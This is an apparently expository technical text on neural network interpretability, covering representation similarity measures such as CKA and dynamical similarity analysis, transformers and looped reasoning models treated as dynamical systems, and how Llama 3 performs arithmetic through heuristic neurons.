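Deleting the small coordinate from the stretched square removes one of the two variables, yet CKA between the states before and after the deletion is 0.99995. The squared Procrustes distance is 0.01, which is also small but about 200 times the difference between CKA and its perfect score of 1. CCA, averaged over the original two dimensions, falls to 0.5.

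Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, ran this kind of test on BERT, an early transformer language model. They deleted principal components from a layer's activity, starting with the smallest, and measured how much each distance changed. They judged the size of a change against the distance between networks that differed only in their random starting weights. They also trained a linear probe to classify the sentiment of sentences from the remaining activity. At the last layer, the probe was 80% accurate before any deletion, compared with 50% for guessing.

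| Measure | Share of components deleted before the change exceeded the baseline | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |

Projection-weighted CCA gives more weight to the correlations that account for more of the activity. It did best here but failed a second test, in which Ding and colleagues compared the layers of BERT models trained from different starting weights. By this measure, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of another than from any other layer of its own model. CKA did much better, placing the two layer 7s closer to each other than either was to layer 4 or 10 of its own model. Procrustes distance performed between the two and could separate layers four or five apart.

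Both tests rely on intuitions about what should count as a large change. For instance, some differences in starting weights do affect what a network can do. Ding and colleagues therefore also checked whether networks with a larger measured distance between them differed more in probe accuracy or in accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of data. Across 30,480 examples, Procrustes distance performed most consistently. But in one group of models, no measure predicted differences in accuracy on unfamiliar data better than chance. Networks can apparently have similar activity on familiar inputs and still behave differently on unfamiliar ones.

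### High scores from unrelated activity

CKA has a more basic problem when there are many units and few inputs. The diagonal entries of XXᵀ are products of each state with itself, so they are positive in every network. These shared positive entries raise the score even when the networks have nothing in common. For two matrices of random numbers, each with N inputs and P units, an approximation that Murphy and colleagues quote simplifies to

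CKA ≈ P / (P + N + 1)

Two sets of random numbers would score about 0.80 with 1,000 inputs and 4,096 units, the width of a layer in Llama 3. With 100 inputs they would score 0.98. The problem is usually less severe for real activity, which is concentrated in fewer directions. The formula then works roughly if we replace P with the participation ratio, so a ratio of 50 and 1,000 inputs give a baseline of 0.05.

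The remedy is to leave out the products of each input with itself, much as the corrected estimate of the participation ratio does. Kornblith's group included such a "debiased" version in an update of their paper. This version can be negative and averages about zero for unrelated activity.

Murphy and colleagues showed how much the correction can matter by comparing two image-recognition networks with human brain recordings. The recordings were functional MRI responses to 720 images and magnetoencephalography (MEG) responses to 1,854. As a control, they shuffled the brain responses so that they no longer matched the images. Ordinary CKA rose through the layers of both networks for both the real and the shuffled data, and for MEG the two sets of scores were equal. Debiased CKA was zero for all the shuffled data, slightly positive for the real MRI data, and showed no alignment with the real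 MEG data.

Recording only a few cells can produce the opposite error. Kang and colleagues show that the principal components of a small sample point in different directions from those of the full population, which lowers both CKA and CCA. This matters mainly for comparisons with brains, since we can read every unit of an artificial network. We can't expect the two errors to cancel, because one depends on the ratio of inputs to units and the other on how much of the population we recorded.

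### Are different models converging?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that as neural networks grow, their representations become more alike, even when one network learns from images and another from text, because they are all approaching the same statistical model of reality. The main evidence was that similarity scores between vision and language models rose with the models' capability.

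*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identified two reasons why such scores would rise without any convergence. Larger models are usually wider, which raises the baseline for CKA. They also have more layers, and researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. The more pairs they compare, the higher the best score is likely to be by chance.

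Their correction works with any similarity measure. They shuffle the inputs of one network, recompute the score, and repeat this 200 times to see what scores arise when the inputs don't match. If τ is the level that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, the calibrated score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if s is below τ. For example, if the observed score is 0.85 and τ is 0.80, the calibrated score is 0.25. When researchers report the best of many layer pairs, they need to shuffle all the layers in the same way and take the best score each time. Correcting each pair separately and then choosing the best still inflates the result.

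Gröger and colleagues repeated the original comparison with 1,024 pairs of images and texts and 204 pairs of models. The ratio of units to inputs ranged from 0.19 to 8. Two equally wide sets of random numbers would score 0.16 at the lowest ratio and 0.89 at the highest by the formula above, so width alone could produce a strong trend.

They then measured how closely each score followed the language models' capability:

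| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The mutual nearest neighbours measure takes the ten inputs closest to each input in one network and counts how many are also among the ten closest in the other. About 1% would match by chance, however wide the networks are, so this measure needed little correction for chance. Its trend also appeared between video and language models if the video model was large enough.

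The evidence for convergence in overall geometry is therefore much weaker than it seemed. Gröger and colleagues describe the calibrated CKA scores as showing no systematic increase, although a correlation of 0.45 is compatible with a weak one. The evidence still supports a narrower claim, that as models become more capable, inputs that are neighbours in one model are increasingly likely to be neighbours in another. The distances between those neighbours don't match, since a version of CKA that responds only to short distances showed no alignment after calibration. The researchers call the narrower claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic one, because networks with the same overall geometry must also have the same neighbours.

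Even real agreement need not come from a better model of the world. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, trained pairs of identical networks on separate noisy samples of the same task. For a simple linear network with more training examples than input dimensions, they derived the correlation between what the two networks learn:

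ρ = S / (S + 1/(α − 1))

where S is the ratio of signal to noise and α is the number of examples per input dimension. If S is 1, the correlation is 0.09 at α = 1.1, 0.5 at α = 2 and 0.8 at α = 5. Below α = 1, where the network can fit its training data exactly, a different formula applies and the correlation is again higher than at α = 1. Nonlinear networks trained on real data showed a similar dip. In all these cases, cleaner data made the networks more alike, but greater similarity did not always go with better performance on new data.

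### Geometry and dynamics in 2,880 networks

For recurrent networks, we want to know whether the states are similar and whether they change in the same way. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues compared these two kinds of similarity in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019). They trained networks on three tasks: the three-bit flip-flop, producing a sine wave at a requested frequency, and adding up one of two noisy signals while ignoring the other. For each task, they combined the four architectures from the sentiment study with two activation functions (tanh and ReLU, which sets negative values to zero), three sizes and four strengths of a penalty on large weights. They trained each of the 96 combinations from 30 random starting points, giving 2,880 networks per task.

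One study compared geometry using singular vector CCA, which keeps enough principal components to explain about 95% of the variance and then applies CCA. It defined the distance between two networks as 1 minus the average correlation. CKA gave similar results.

In one study, researchers compared dynamics on the flip-flop task by finding each network's fixed points and turning them into a graph. They started the network 100 times close to each fixed point and recorded which fixed point it reached. Each link in the graph gave the probability of going from one fixed point to another, and the distance between two networks was the distance between their tables of these probabilities. This measure ignores the shape of the path the network takes to a fixed point.

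On all three tasks, the geometry differed systematically between architectures and between activation functions, but the fixed points varied much less. Flip-flop networks of every architecture had eight attractors with saddles between them, and their graphs were very similar. In the sine-wave networks, each requested frequency had one fixed point with a pair of eigenvalues that produced rotation, as in Sussillo and Barak's network.

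The third task was a partial exception. All the networks shared a strategy, an approximate line attractor, but the fixed points along it were connected differently in the tanh networks than in the ReLU networks. The simple networks stored the running total in a single direction with an eigenvalue near 1, whereas the gated networks spread it over many directions.

Similarity scores can also be misleading. Maheswaranathan and colleagues ran simple recurrent networks with random, untrained weights on inputs from the same task. On average, trained ReLU networks were more similar to untrained ReLU networks, which can't do the task, than to trained tanh networks, which can. The activation function bends the paths through state space in a way that a linear transformation can't undo, and this affected the score more than learning did.

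Comparing graphs requires each network to have the same number of fixed points, so the researchers had to discard the less than 10% of flip-flop networks that had an unusual number. A graph of fixed points also omits short-lived movements, like those that handle "not" in the sentiment networks, so two networks with the same graph could still differ in important ways.

### Dynamical similarity analysis

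Finding every network's fixed points is laborious, and it is impossible if we have only recordings and can't run the system from new states. *Beyond Geometry* (Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues, 2023) proposed dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), which needs only recorded activity.

DSA aims to test whether two systems are conjugate. Systems with updates f and g are conjugate if some continuous, reversible relabelling h of the states satisfies h(f(x)) = g(h(x)), which means that updating and then relabelling gives the same result as relabelling and then updating. For example, x → x/2 and y → y/8 are conjugate through y = x³, because (x/2)³ = x³/8. Conjugate systems have the same number and types of fixed points, but their states can trace very different shapes.

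The relabelling could be almost any function, so searching for it directly is hard. DSA avoids this search by first approximating each system as linear:

1. Join the state at each moment to several earlier states to make one long vector. These are called delay coordinates.
2. Reduce these vectors to their r leading components.
3. Fit the matrix A that best predicts the next vector from the current one.
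4. Do the same for the other system to get a matrix A′, and find the rotation or reflection C that makes A and CA′C⁻¹ as similar as possible. The remaining difference is the distance.

The earlier states help because they contain information about where the activity is heading. Suppose we record one unit that follows cos(ωt). No fixed multiplier takes each value to the next, because the unit passes through the same value on the way up and on the way down. But

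cos(ω(t + 1)) = 2cos(ω) · cos(ωt) − cos(ω(t − 1))

so a linear rule that uses the current and previous values is exact. Its matrix has a pair of eigenvalues that rotate by the angle ω at every step. For nonlinear systems, Koopman operator theory shows that functions of the state always change linearly if we keep track of enough of them, which may mean infinitely many. Delay coordinates provide a finite approximation. In the fourth step, the matrix C appears twice because changing the coordinates affects both the state that goes into the rule and the state that comes out.

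Ostrow and colleagues tested DSA on cases where comparing geometry and comparing dynamics give different results. They trained 240 flip-flop networks with various architectures and activation functions. Procrustes distance grouped the networks by architecture, as in the earlier study. DSA distances were close to zero between all the networks, and a classifier using these distances identified the architecture only slightly better than chance.

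For the reverse case, they simulated three kinds of noisy decision network: one with two attractors, one with a line attractor and one whose activity always leaks back to a single fixed point. They chose the inputs so that the average paths were indistinguishable. Procrustes distance could not separate the three kinds, but DSA separated them almost perfectly. The noise makes this possible because the dynamics determine whether a small random push grows, persists or fades. However, the comparison favoured DSA, which received the individual noisy trials while Procrustes received only the averages.

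They also reshaped a ring attractor without breaking it, and the DSA distance stayed between 0.05 and 0.12. Then they gradually closed an open curve into a ring. The distance from the starting curve stayed near zero for most of the way, then jumped to almost π/2, halfway along the distance scale, slightly before the ring was complete. The researchers had expected the jump to come early because the data were noisy.

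Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical similarity analysis can identify compositional dynamics developing in RNNs*, ran a more independent test. It relied on the finding that networks reuse dynamical motifs when a new task combines old ones. The more of the relevant subtasks a network has already trained on, the more its dynamics should resemble those of a network trained directly on the combined task. Of DSA, CKA and Procrustes, only DSA showed this pattern. In a simpler test with simulated noisy attractors, DSA had only a very slight advantage, and its distances were the furthest from zero when the underlying systems were identical. DSA is therefore better for ranking pairs of networks by similarity than for deciding whether two networks have the same dynamics.

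### Objections to dynamical similarity analysis

DSA assumes that a system's activity depends only on its own past, but most networks also receive inputs. Suppose a unit follows x → 0.5x + u, and the input u is multiplied by 0.9 at each step. Before long, x is also multiplied by about 0.9 at each step. An analyst who didn't know about the input would conclude that the unit has a much longer memory than it does.

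*InputDSA* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2026) fits one matrix for the internal dynamics and another for the effect of the input. Huang and colleagues tested the method on simulated networks that combined one of two internal rules with one of two input rules, recording only 2 of 20 dimensions. On a scale where 1 is perfect, DSA's distances scored 0.60 at separating networks with different internal rules, and InputDSA's scored 0.94. InputDSA can also separate networks by their input rules, which DSA can't attempt, and it scored 0.83 on that task. The method requires the inputs, although Huang and colleagues found that a sufficiently similar substitute often works.

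The analyst also has to choose how many components to keep. *Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues, 2025) estimates this number automatically by discarding components no larger than those noise would produce. It also speeds up the search for the best alignment, which makes it practical to compare large collections of networks.

These repairs still align the matrices by rotation, which *Beyond DSA* (Godara, Tay and Mattar, 2026) argues is the wrong test. Relabelling the states changes the fitted matrix, but usually not by a rotation. For example, the systems x → x/2 and y → y/8 are conjugate, but a linear fit to recordings gives 0.5 for one and 0.125 for the other, and no rotation can make these equal. In one test, Godara and colleagues relabelled the states of a simple system that contracts to a point. As the relabelling became stronger, the DSA distance, scaled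 for the number of components, rose from zero to between 0.5 and 0.8, although every version was conjugate to the original.

A rotation can also align systems that are not conjugate. In one example, two systems shift endless sequences of symbols by one place. The first uses two symbols and the second uses three. The first has 2ⁿ sequences that return to their starting point after n shifts and the second has 3ⁿ, so no relabelling can match the two systems. Yet a rotation can perfectly align their full, infinite-dimensional linear operators.

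Godara and colleagues' alternative considers only alignments that come from an actual relabelling of states. In the contracting system, the distance it measured never exceeded about 0.08, but they had given it a family of possible relabellings that included the correct one. Nobody knows the right family for two trained networks with hundreds of units, so their objection is more convincing than their alternative.

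Conjugacy may also be the wrong thing to measure. It treats a memory that loses half its content at each step as equivalent to one that loses seven-eighths, though the first is much more useful. DSA distinguishes the two, which could be an advantage for someone studying memory, but then a large distance can't be taken as evidence that two networks use different mechanisms. *Pixels over Symbols* (2026) still applies the original method to models that process sequences of up to six images. The images drive the activity at every step, so the objections about inputs and alignment both apply.

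### What a high or low score supports

If two networks have a high CKA score that remains high after debiasing or calibration, we can infer that their largest directions of variation arrange the tested inputs in much the same way. The networks may still contain different information, because a variable that accounts for little variance could be missing from one of them.

Two networks can have a low CKA score and still carry the same information, because stretching a network's activity along some directions can lower the score without removing any information. To check whether the information differs, we can fit linear maps between the networks in both directions and test them on new inputs. If there are many more inputs than units and some direction in the first network's activity still can't be predicted from the second, then no weighted sum of the second network's units carries that signal.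 The networks then differ in what a linear readout can recover, although the first network may not use the signal.

Near-perfect similarity also does not guarantee that two networks compute their outputs in the same way. In the toy network, the third unit could compute AB by replacing negative values of A + B − 1 with zero. Suppose a second network has the same u1 and u2, but its third unit, v, replaces negative values of 1 − A − B with zero, so it is active only when both inputs are 0. The second network computes exclusive-or as 2 − u1 − 2v for all four inputs. The two networks have a CKA score of 0.95. Their CCA score is 1 because v equals 1 − A − B + AB, which is a weighted sum of the first network's units plus a constant.

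We could even translate the first network's states into the second network's coordinates and patch them in, and every answer would be correct. The difference appears only when we disturb the step that produces the third unit's value. Lowering the constant by 1 makes the first network wrong only on (1,1) and the second wrong only on (0,0).

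## Can a transformer be studied as a dynamical system?

Fixed-point analysis needs a rule that repeats, but each layer of an ordinary transformer has its own weights. If h(ℓ) is the state of the residual stream before layer ℓ, the next state is

h(ℓ + 1) = h(ℓ) + f(h(ℓ))

where f is a different function for each layer. Layer 6 may change a state that layer 5 leaves alone, and after the last layer the process stops. There is no single map whose fixed points we could find.

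Eigenvalues also lose their usual meaning. Suppose one layer's Jacobian turns a displacement (x, y) into (2y, 0), and the next layer's turns (x, y) into (0, 2x). Both Jacobians have only zero eigenvalues, and applying either one twice sends every displacement to zero. But if the two alternate, (0, 1) becomes (2, 0) and then (0, 4), so the displacement grows fourfold every two layers.

One way around the problem is to treat each generated token as a time step, since a transformer uses the same weights for every token. Ugail and Howard (2026) did this with GPT-2-medium in *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*. They combined two measures from brain research, long-range correlation and variability in synchrony, into an index. The index was higher for reasoning prompts than for requests to repeat a phrase, but it doesn't identify a mechanism behind the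 difference. The more common proposal is to treat each layer as a time step.

### Depth as time

Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, recorded the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of 1,000 text samples. They took one reading before the attention heads and one before the MLP in each of the 32 layers, which gave 64 sublayers of 4,096 units each. The correlation between each unit's value at one sublayer and its value at the next was above 0.8 even in the earliest layers and rose with depth. They found this surprising because the residual stream has no privileged basis.

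However, we should expect this continuity because the residual stream is a running sum. If a unit's value is the sum of k independent updates of equal variance, its correlation with its value after the next update is √(k/(k + 1)), which is 0.71 after one update, 0.95 after ten and 0.99 after fifty. The same holds along any direction in state space, so the correlation doesn't require a privileged basis.

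Fernando and Guitchounts also plotted each unit's value against its rate of change across the sublayers and counted how many full turns the path made. The average was 10.74 turns per unit, compared with about zero when they shuffled the order of the layers. They likened the motion to unstable periodic orbits.

But every rise and fall adds to a clockwise rotation in such a plot, whatever caused it, because the path moves right when the rate of change is positive and left when it is negative. If we estimate the rate of change at each sublayer from the values on either side, a random walk with independent, normally distributed steps turns by √2/8 of a circle per step on average. Over 64 sublayers this adds up to about 11 turns, very close to the reported figure.

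The shuffled control doesn't rule out this explanation. If each point keeps its rate of change when the order is shuffled, then every order is as likely as its reverse. An order and its reverse turn in opposite directions, so the average rotation across shuffles is zero for any data. Shuffling also destroys the smoothness of a running sum, so random walks with updates of the same length would be a better control.

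In their third experiment, they replaced the model's state at a chosen layer and followed the next 12 sublayers. To get the replacement states, they pooled the states from all layers, found the first two principal components, and marked out a grid of points, typically ten by ten, in the plane those components define. The state tended to return towards its usual path after replacements at layers 7, 15 and 23, but often ended up far from it after replacements at layers 0 and 31. Fernando and Guitchounts suggest that the model corrects its own errors.

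This is better evidence than the rotations. If the updates didn't depend on the state, a displaced running sum would stay displaced, so the later layers must respond to the change. It is less clear what those layers restore. Each replacement state has average values in every direction outside the plane, which removes most of what distinguishes one text from another. The state could return to its usual path in the plane even if the model had lost the content of the prompt. Comparing the model's next-token predictions before and after the replacement would help settle this. Fernando and Guitchounts also suggest gentler tests, such as adding noise or swapping in activity from another input.

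### Jacobians of the residual stream

We can compute a Jacobian for each layer without assuming that the layers share a rule. Fernando and Guitchounts did this in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) for Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. For OLMo, they also analysed the untrained network, with the same architecture but random weights. Comparing the two OLMo networks can separate the effects of training from those of the architecture, which the layer shuffle could not do.

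In every model, about 98% of the eigenvalues came in complex pairs, which correspond to rotation. This is close to what we would expect by chance. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of independent normal random numbers has about 51 real eigenvalues on average, so nearly 99% of its eigenvalues are complex.

A second finding depends more on training. The researchers measured the overlap between the directions that a layer amplifies most and the directions in which the amplified activity comes out. The overlap is 1 for a symmetric matrix, which only stretches or shrinks activity along fixed perpendicular directions. In Llama, it rose from 0.04 at layer 2 to 0.70 at layer 29. Most of this rise came from the part of the state that passes through each layer unchanged. When the researchers subtracted that part, the overlap stayed below about 0.20 at every layer. The late layers therefore look symmetric largely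 because they change the state less. In OLMo, training lowered the middle layers' overlap from 0.95 to 0.65.

The product of the Jacobians describes how a small change at an early layer affects the final state. The researchers used the effective rank to measure how many directions contribute substantially to this effect. The effective rank is exp(−Σ p·ln p), where p is each direction's share of the total squared amplification, and it equals n if n directions have equal shares. It was 436 for Llama's last layer alone, but only 6.7 for all 32 layers together. In OLMo it was about 326 before training and 42 afterwards, so training is responsible for much of the narrowing.

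Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that only about seven of the 4,096 input directions survive from end to end. This conclusion is too strong, because effective rank measures how unequally the network amplifies directions, not how many get through. If a network amplified one direction tenfold and passed 99 others through at their original strength, its effective rank would be only about 20, but it would have lost none of the 100, and a later layer could still use the weaker ones.

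They also removed only the part of the Jacobians that lets one mode of activity feed into another, keeping every eigenvalue the same. That part causes the transient growth that eigenvalues don't reveal. Llama's effective rank rose from 7.1 to 45.4, so an analyst who looked only at eigenvalues would miss most of what causes the narrowing. The experiment altered the linear approximation and not the model, so we can't tell from it how the model's text would change.

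### Transformers that repeat a block

Some ordinary transformers nearly repeat a rule across layers. In *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) noticed that the layers of vision transformers fall into a few consecutive groups with similar states. Since different operations can produce similar states, they trained a substitute network to reproduce the states at every layer using only a few blocks, each applied many times. With two blocks, the substitute kept 96% of the accuracy of DINOv2, a widely used vision model, and with three it kept 98%. Swapping layers within a group preserved DINOv2's accuracy, but swapping layers between groups destroyed it. Two or three repeated rules can therefore approximate DINOv2, though only the substitute repeats them exactly.

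A looped language model sends the residual stream through the same group of layers several times, which adds computation without adding weights. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four such models on 256 school mathematics problems. They repeated the loop 128 times and measured how far each earlier state was from the last one.

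| Model | Typical loops in training | Input added again at every loop | Approaches a fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn-0125 | 32 | yes | yes |
| Retrofitted Llama | 32 | yes | yes |
| Parcae 770M | 8 | yes | yes |
| Ouro 1.4B | 4 | no | no |

When the loop reaches a fixed point, each layer can still change the state, but the state after any given layer is the same on every pass. Suppose that the loop has two layers, B₁ and B₂, and that x is a fixed point of the whole loop, so B₂(B₁(x)) = x. Let y = B₁(x) be the state after the first layer. Then B₁(B₂(y)) = B₁(x) = y, so y is a fixed point of the loop that starts at the second layer. For example, if B₁ halves a number and adds 3, and B₂ halves the result, the state settles into alternating between 4 after B₁ and 2 after B₂.

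The attention patterns settle too, because they depend on the states. Once a model is near its fixed points, every loop repeats the same sequence of operations. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) reports that different tokens in one text need different numbers of loops to settle in Huginn, and that this number has little to do with a token's position. Blayney and colleagues found that, without a system prompt, only about 0.02% of Huginn's tokens failed to settle, for example by circling indefinitely, although this figure depends on thresholds they chose by eye.

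Adding the input again at every loop, called input injection, helps to explain which models converge. In models that don't normalise the residual stream, we can write the update as

x(t + 1) = A·x(t) + B·e + nonlinear terms

where e is the input. Without injection, A is the identity matrix, which carries the old state forward at full strength, and all its eigenvalues are 1. With injection, A is a learned matrix that can shrink the old state. Its largest eigenvalue had a magnitude of 0.48 in the retrofitted Llama. In randomly initialised networks, none of the designs without injection was stable. Injection stabilised most designs but not the one that Ouro uses.

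Injection also allows a model to settle at a fixed point that depends on the input. For example, the rule x → x/2 + e, where e is the input, converges to 2e from any starting point, while x → x/2 always converges to zero. A looped model that received its input only as a starting state would need many fixed points, as the flip-flop network has, to distinguish different inputs.

### Running extra loops

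Once a model has reached a fixed point, extra loops neither harm nor improve its output. To test how stability affects performance over extra loops, Blayney and colleagues trained small versions of Parcae in which a single number, ρ, replaced the matrix A. They trained the models with at most 16 loops, then ran them for up to 128. The model with ρ = 0.25 kept steady states and predicted text about as well as before. With ρ = 1, the states kept growing and the predictions got worse. Because little else differed between the models, this is good evidence that stability helps a model keep predicting well when it runs for more loops than it did in training.

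Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, tried to make Ouro more stable by penalising large eigenvalues of the loop's Jacobian during fine-tuning. They also varied the number of loops in training. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy changed as follows:

| Version of Ouro 1.4B | 4 loops | 8 loops |
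|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.2% | 58.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 80.1% | 60.1% |
| Fine-tuning with penalty and varied loops | 82.0% | 74.5% |

The new training reduced the decline but did not prevent it. The penalty uses only one step of the usual method for estimating the largest eigenvalue, so it partly measures how much the Jacobian stretches activity in the short term.

Stability did not guarantee accuracy in their smaller experiments on four-digit addition. Networks that normalised the whole residual stream after each update kept their states within bounds, but their accuracy fell as the states moved towards an attractor. Training a model with more loops can also make it perform worse. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) compared versions of a coding model trained with different numbers of loops. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the score rose from 43.0% without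 looping to 64.4% with two loops, then dropped to 27.6% with three.

### Does convergence mean the answer is finished?

Convergence shows only that the state has stopped changing. We have to check separately whether it has stopped at a correct answer, which depends on where training has put the fixed points.

The clearest evidence comes from the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a small looped network that solves 55% of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles. In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) found that its state sometimes settled at a fixed point that gave a wrong solution. For one puzzle, they started the network from many points in a plane that contained both a correct and a wrong fixed point. The network reached the solution in one or two loops when it started nearer the correct one, but when it started nearer the wrong one, it stayed there for many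 loops or permanently, much as a flip-flop network keeps the wrong bit if a pulse is too weak. The wrong solution broke few Sudoku rules, and the number of broken rules rose slightly at first along the straight line from the wrong state to the correct one.

The network could also move away from a correct answer after reaching it. When Ren and Liu gave it easy puzzles with only one row or one cell missing, it stayed at the correct solution only about 75% of the time, probably because its training set contained only hard puzzles. When they added partly solved puzzles to the training set, this problem disappeared and accuracy on the hard puzzles rose to 59.9%.

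The state the network settled into also depended on irrelevant details. Swapping digits, such as by writing every 3 as a 7 and every 7 as a 3, gives an equivalent puzzle. When Ren and Liu ran nine relabelled versions and took a majority vote among the runs that halted, accuracy rose from 55.0% to 73.2%. They describe the network as guessing, partly because its error on a given puzzle often stays flat for many loops and then suddenly drops to zero. The wrong fixed points are better evidence for this than the sudden drops, because a hidden state can improve gradually before the output changes, as it did in the grokking experiments.

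Making a loop converge faster can make its answer wrong. *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) describes a looped Sudoku solver with an adjustable strength of input injection. At the trained strength of 0.47, the loop reached an attracting fixed point on 91% of puzzles. Above 0.7, it converged within a few steps to a single fixed point that no longer solved the puzzle.

A model may also reach its answer before its state stops changing. Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, studied oscillation around correct solutions in HRM and in the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model (FPRM), which halts when its state stops changing. A slowly decaying oscillation can delay convergence in everything it feeds into. Suppose u is multiplied by −0.95 at each step and e follows e → 0.5e + u. Without u, e would fall to 1% of its size in seven steps. With u, it shrinks by only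 5% per step in the long run, so the same reduction takes about 90 steps.

Park and Rusch tested this by removing the oscillating part of the state once, close to the solution, and then letting the network run normally. The Jacobian at the solution accurately predicted how much sooner the rest of the state would settle. FPRM's answer didn't change, so at this late stage the oscillation only delayed settling. But when they suppressed the oscillation throughout the run, starting before the output had stabilised, performance fell. An analyst therefore can't tell from the shape of the motion whether the network's performance depends on it.

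They also built a model, QRR, that ignores certain rotations of its state when deciding whether to halt, because they don't affect its readout. On the hard Sudokus, FPRM halted on every puzzle and was wrong on 8.9% of them. QRR halted on 98.0% and was wrong on 0.1% of those. Convergence can thus be a very reliable sign of a correct answer for a particular model and task, but the researchers could establish this only by comparing the answers with the solutions.

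### When the fixed point moves

Alongside its state, the Continuous Thought Machine keeps a running average of how strongly pairs of neurons are active together, which it uses to select which parts of the image to process and to produce its prediction. This average changes at every step, and the network's fixed point moves with it. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* finds each fixed point by holding the average constant. The mean distance from the state to the previous step's fixed point was 5.9 units, compared with 41.4 to the current one.

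Most of this movement depended little on the image. The average path over all images accounted for 77% of the fixed point's squared movement per step. Information about an image's class appeared as an offset from the average path. This offset lay almost entirely outside the two directions in which the path varied most, so a plot of those two directions would show little of it.

In a further experiment, the researcher froze the state after step 4 of 50 but let the running average continue. The network's certainty rose above its usual level, but its accuracy fell from 73% to 28%. Freezing the state after step 10 or 20 reduced accuracy to 2–3%. Feeding the normal states into the average in random order left the final accuracy at 72%. The network's accuracy therefore depends on the variety of states along the path, and neither their order nor the final state is enough to replace that variety.

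### What happens before the state settles

In the flip-flop network, the fixed points are the memory, so describing them explains much of the computation. But a looped model that solves a problem computes its answer before it reaches the fixed point. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) proves that measurements taken after a model has settled do not constrain what it did earlier. Whichever method the model used, skipping a late loop doesn't change the output, and the Jacobian is the same on every late loop.

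The same study trained 64 looped transformers to perfect accuracy on problems of the lengths seen in training. On longer problems, their accuracy ranged from 0 to 100%, and from 10% to 95% even among models that differed only in their random seeds. All of them settled well before the last loop, so measurements at the end could not be used to rank them by how well they generalised. *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers* (2026) likewise found that networks with the same architecture and accuracy can have qualitatively different dynamics, depending mainly on their initial weights. To find out how such a network solves a problem, we must alter its state during the early loops, while the answer can still change.

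## What does a population description add when arithmetic is done by hundreds of heuristics?

When an ordinary transformer completes "226 − 68 =" with a single token, it computes the answer in one pass through its layers, so there is no loop to analyse. Two papers explain how mid-sized language models do this. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) describes hundreds of heuristic neurons, each of which responds to a simple numerical pattern. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) describes a helix on which each number has a position. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) places such accounts in opposing camps, one crediting models with an algorithm and the other with pattern matching. But both accounts could be right if each heuristic neuron responds to one part of the helix.

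### Finding the neurons that matter

Nikankin and colleagues studied Llama 3 8B in most detail and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Llama 3 has a single token for each whole number up to about 1,000, so "226 − 68 =" takes four tokens and the answer takes one.

To find the components that affect the answer, they used activation patching, replacing the activity of one MLP or attention head at a time with its activity on an unrelated problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and measuring the change in the probabilities of the two problems' answers. Six attention heads were enough for addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication needed 20. The most general of these heads copy the operands and the operator to the last position, where the MLPs in the second half of the network produce the answer. Linear probes could recover the answer accurately only at that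 position, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

To test the resulting circuit, the researchers replaced the output of every other component with its average over many arithmetic problems. They divided the correct answer's score by the highest score of any token, and called this ratio NL. Faithfulness is then

F = (NL(circuit) − NL(nothing)) / (NL(whole model) − NL(nothing))

where "nothing" means that every component has its average output. Faithfulness averaged 0.96 over the four operations. This does not mean that the circuit got 96% of the answers right. NL is 1 when the correct answer has the top score and slightly below 1 when another token narrowly beats it, so a circuit that was always narrowly wrong could also score 0.96.

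The researchers then patched individual neurons. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to keep faithfulness high. Nearly half of the neurons important for each operation were unique to it, so the researchers analysed the four operations separately.

### Following 226 − 68

In the first layer's MLP, one of the important neurons responds to numbers above 100, so it is active on 226. Another responds to numbers that end in 8, so it is active on 68. Attention heads in layers 2, 15 and 16 copy the minus sign, 68 and 226 to the last position. In layer 24, neuron 12,439 responds to subtraction problems with results between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the tokens in that range.

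Other neurons contribute little to this problem. One in layer 29 responds when the result is a multiple of 8, which 158 is not. One in layer 30 responds when the two operands are equal, and it raises the score of the answer 0.

A few such neurons can together single out 158 even if none of them does so alone. Suppose that, besides the range neuron, one neuron raises the scores of results that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, another raises those of even results, and a third raises those of results with a tens digit of 5. Of the 31 numbers whose scores the range neuron raises, 153, 158, 163, 168, 173 and 178 have the right remainder. Of those six, 158, 168 and 178 are even, and only 158 has a tens digit of 5. The neurons don't rule out other numbers, but 158 is the only one whose score all four raise.

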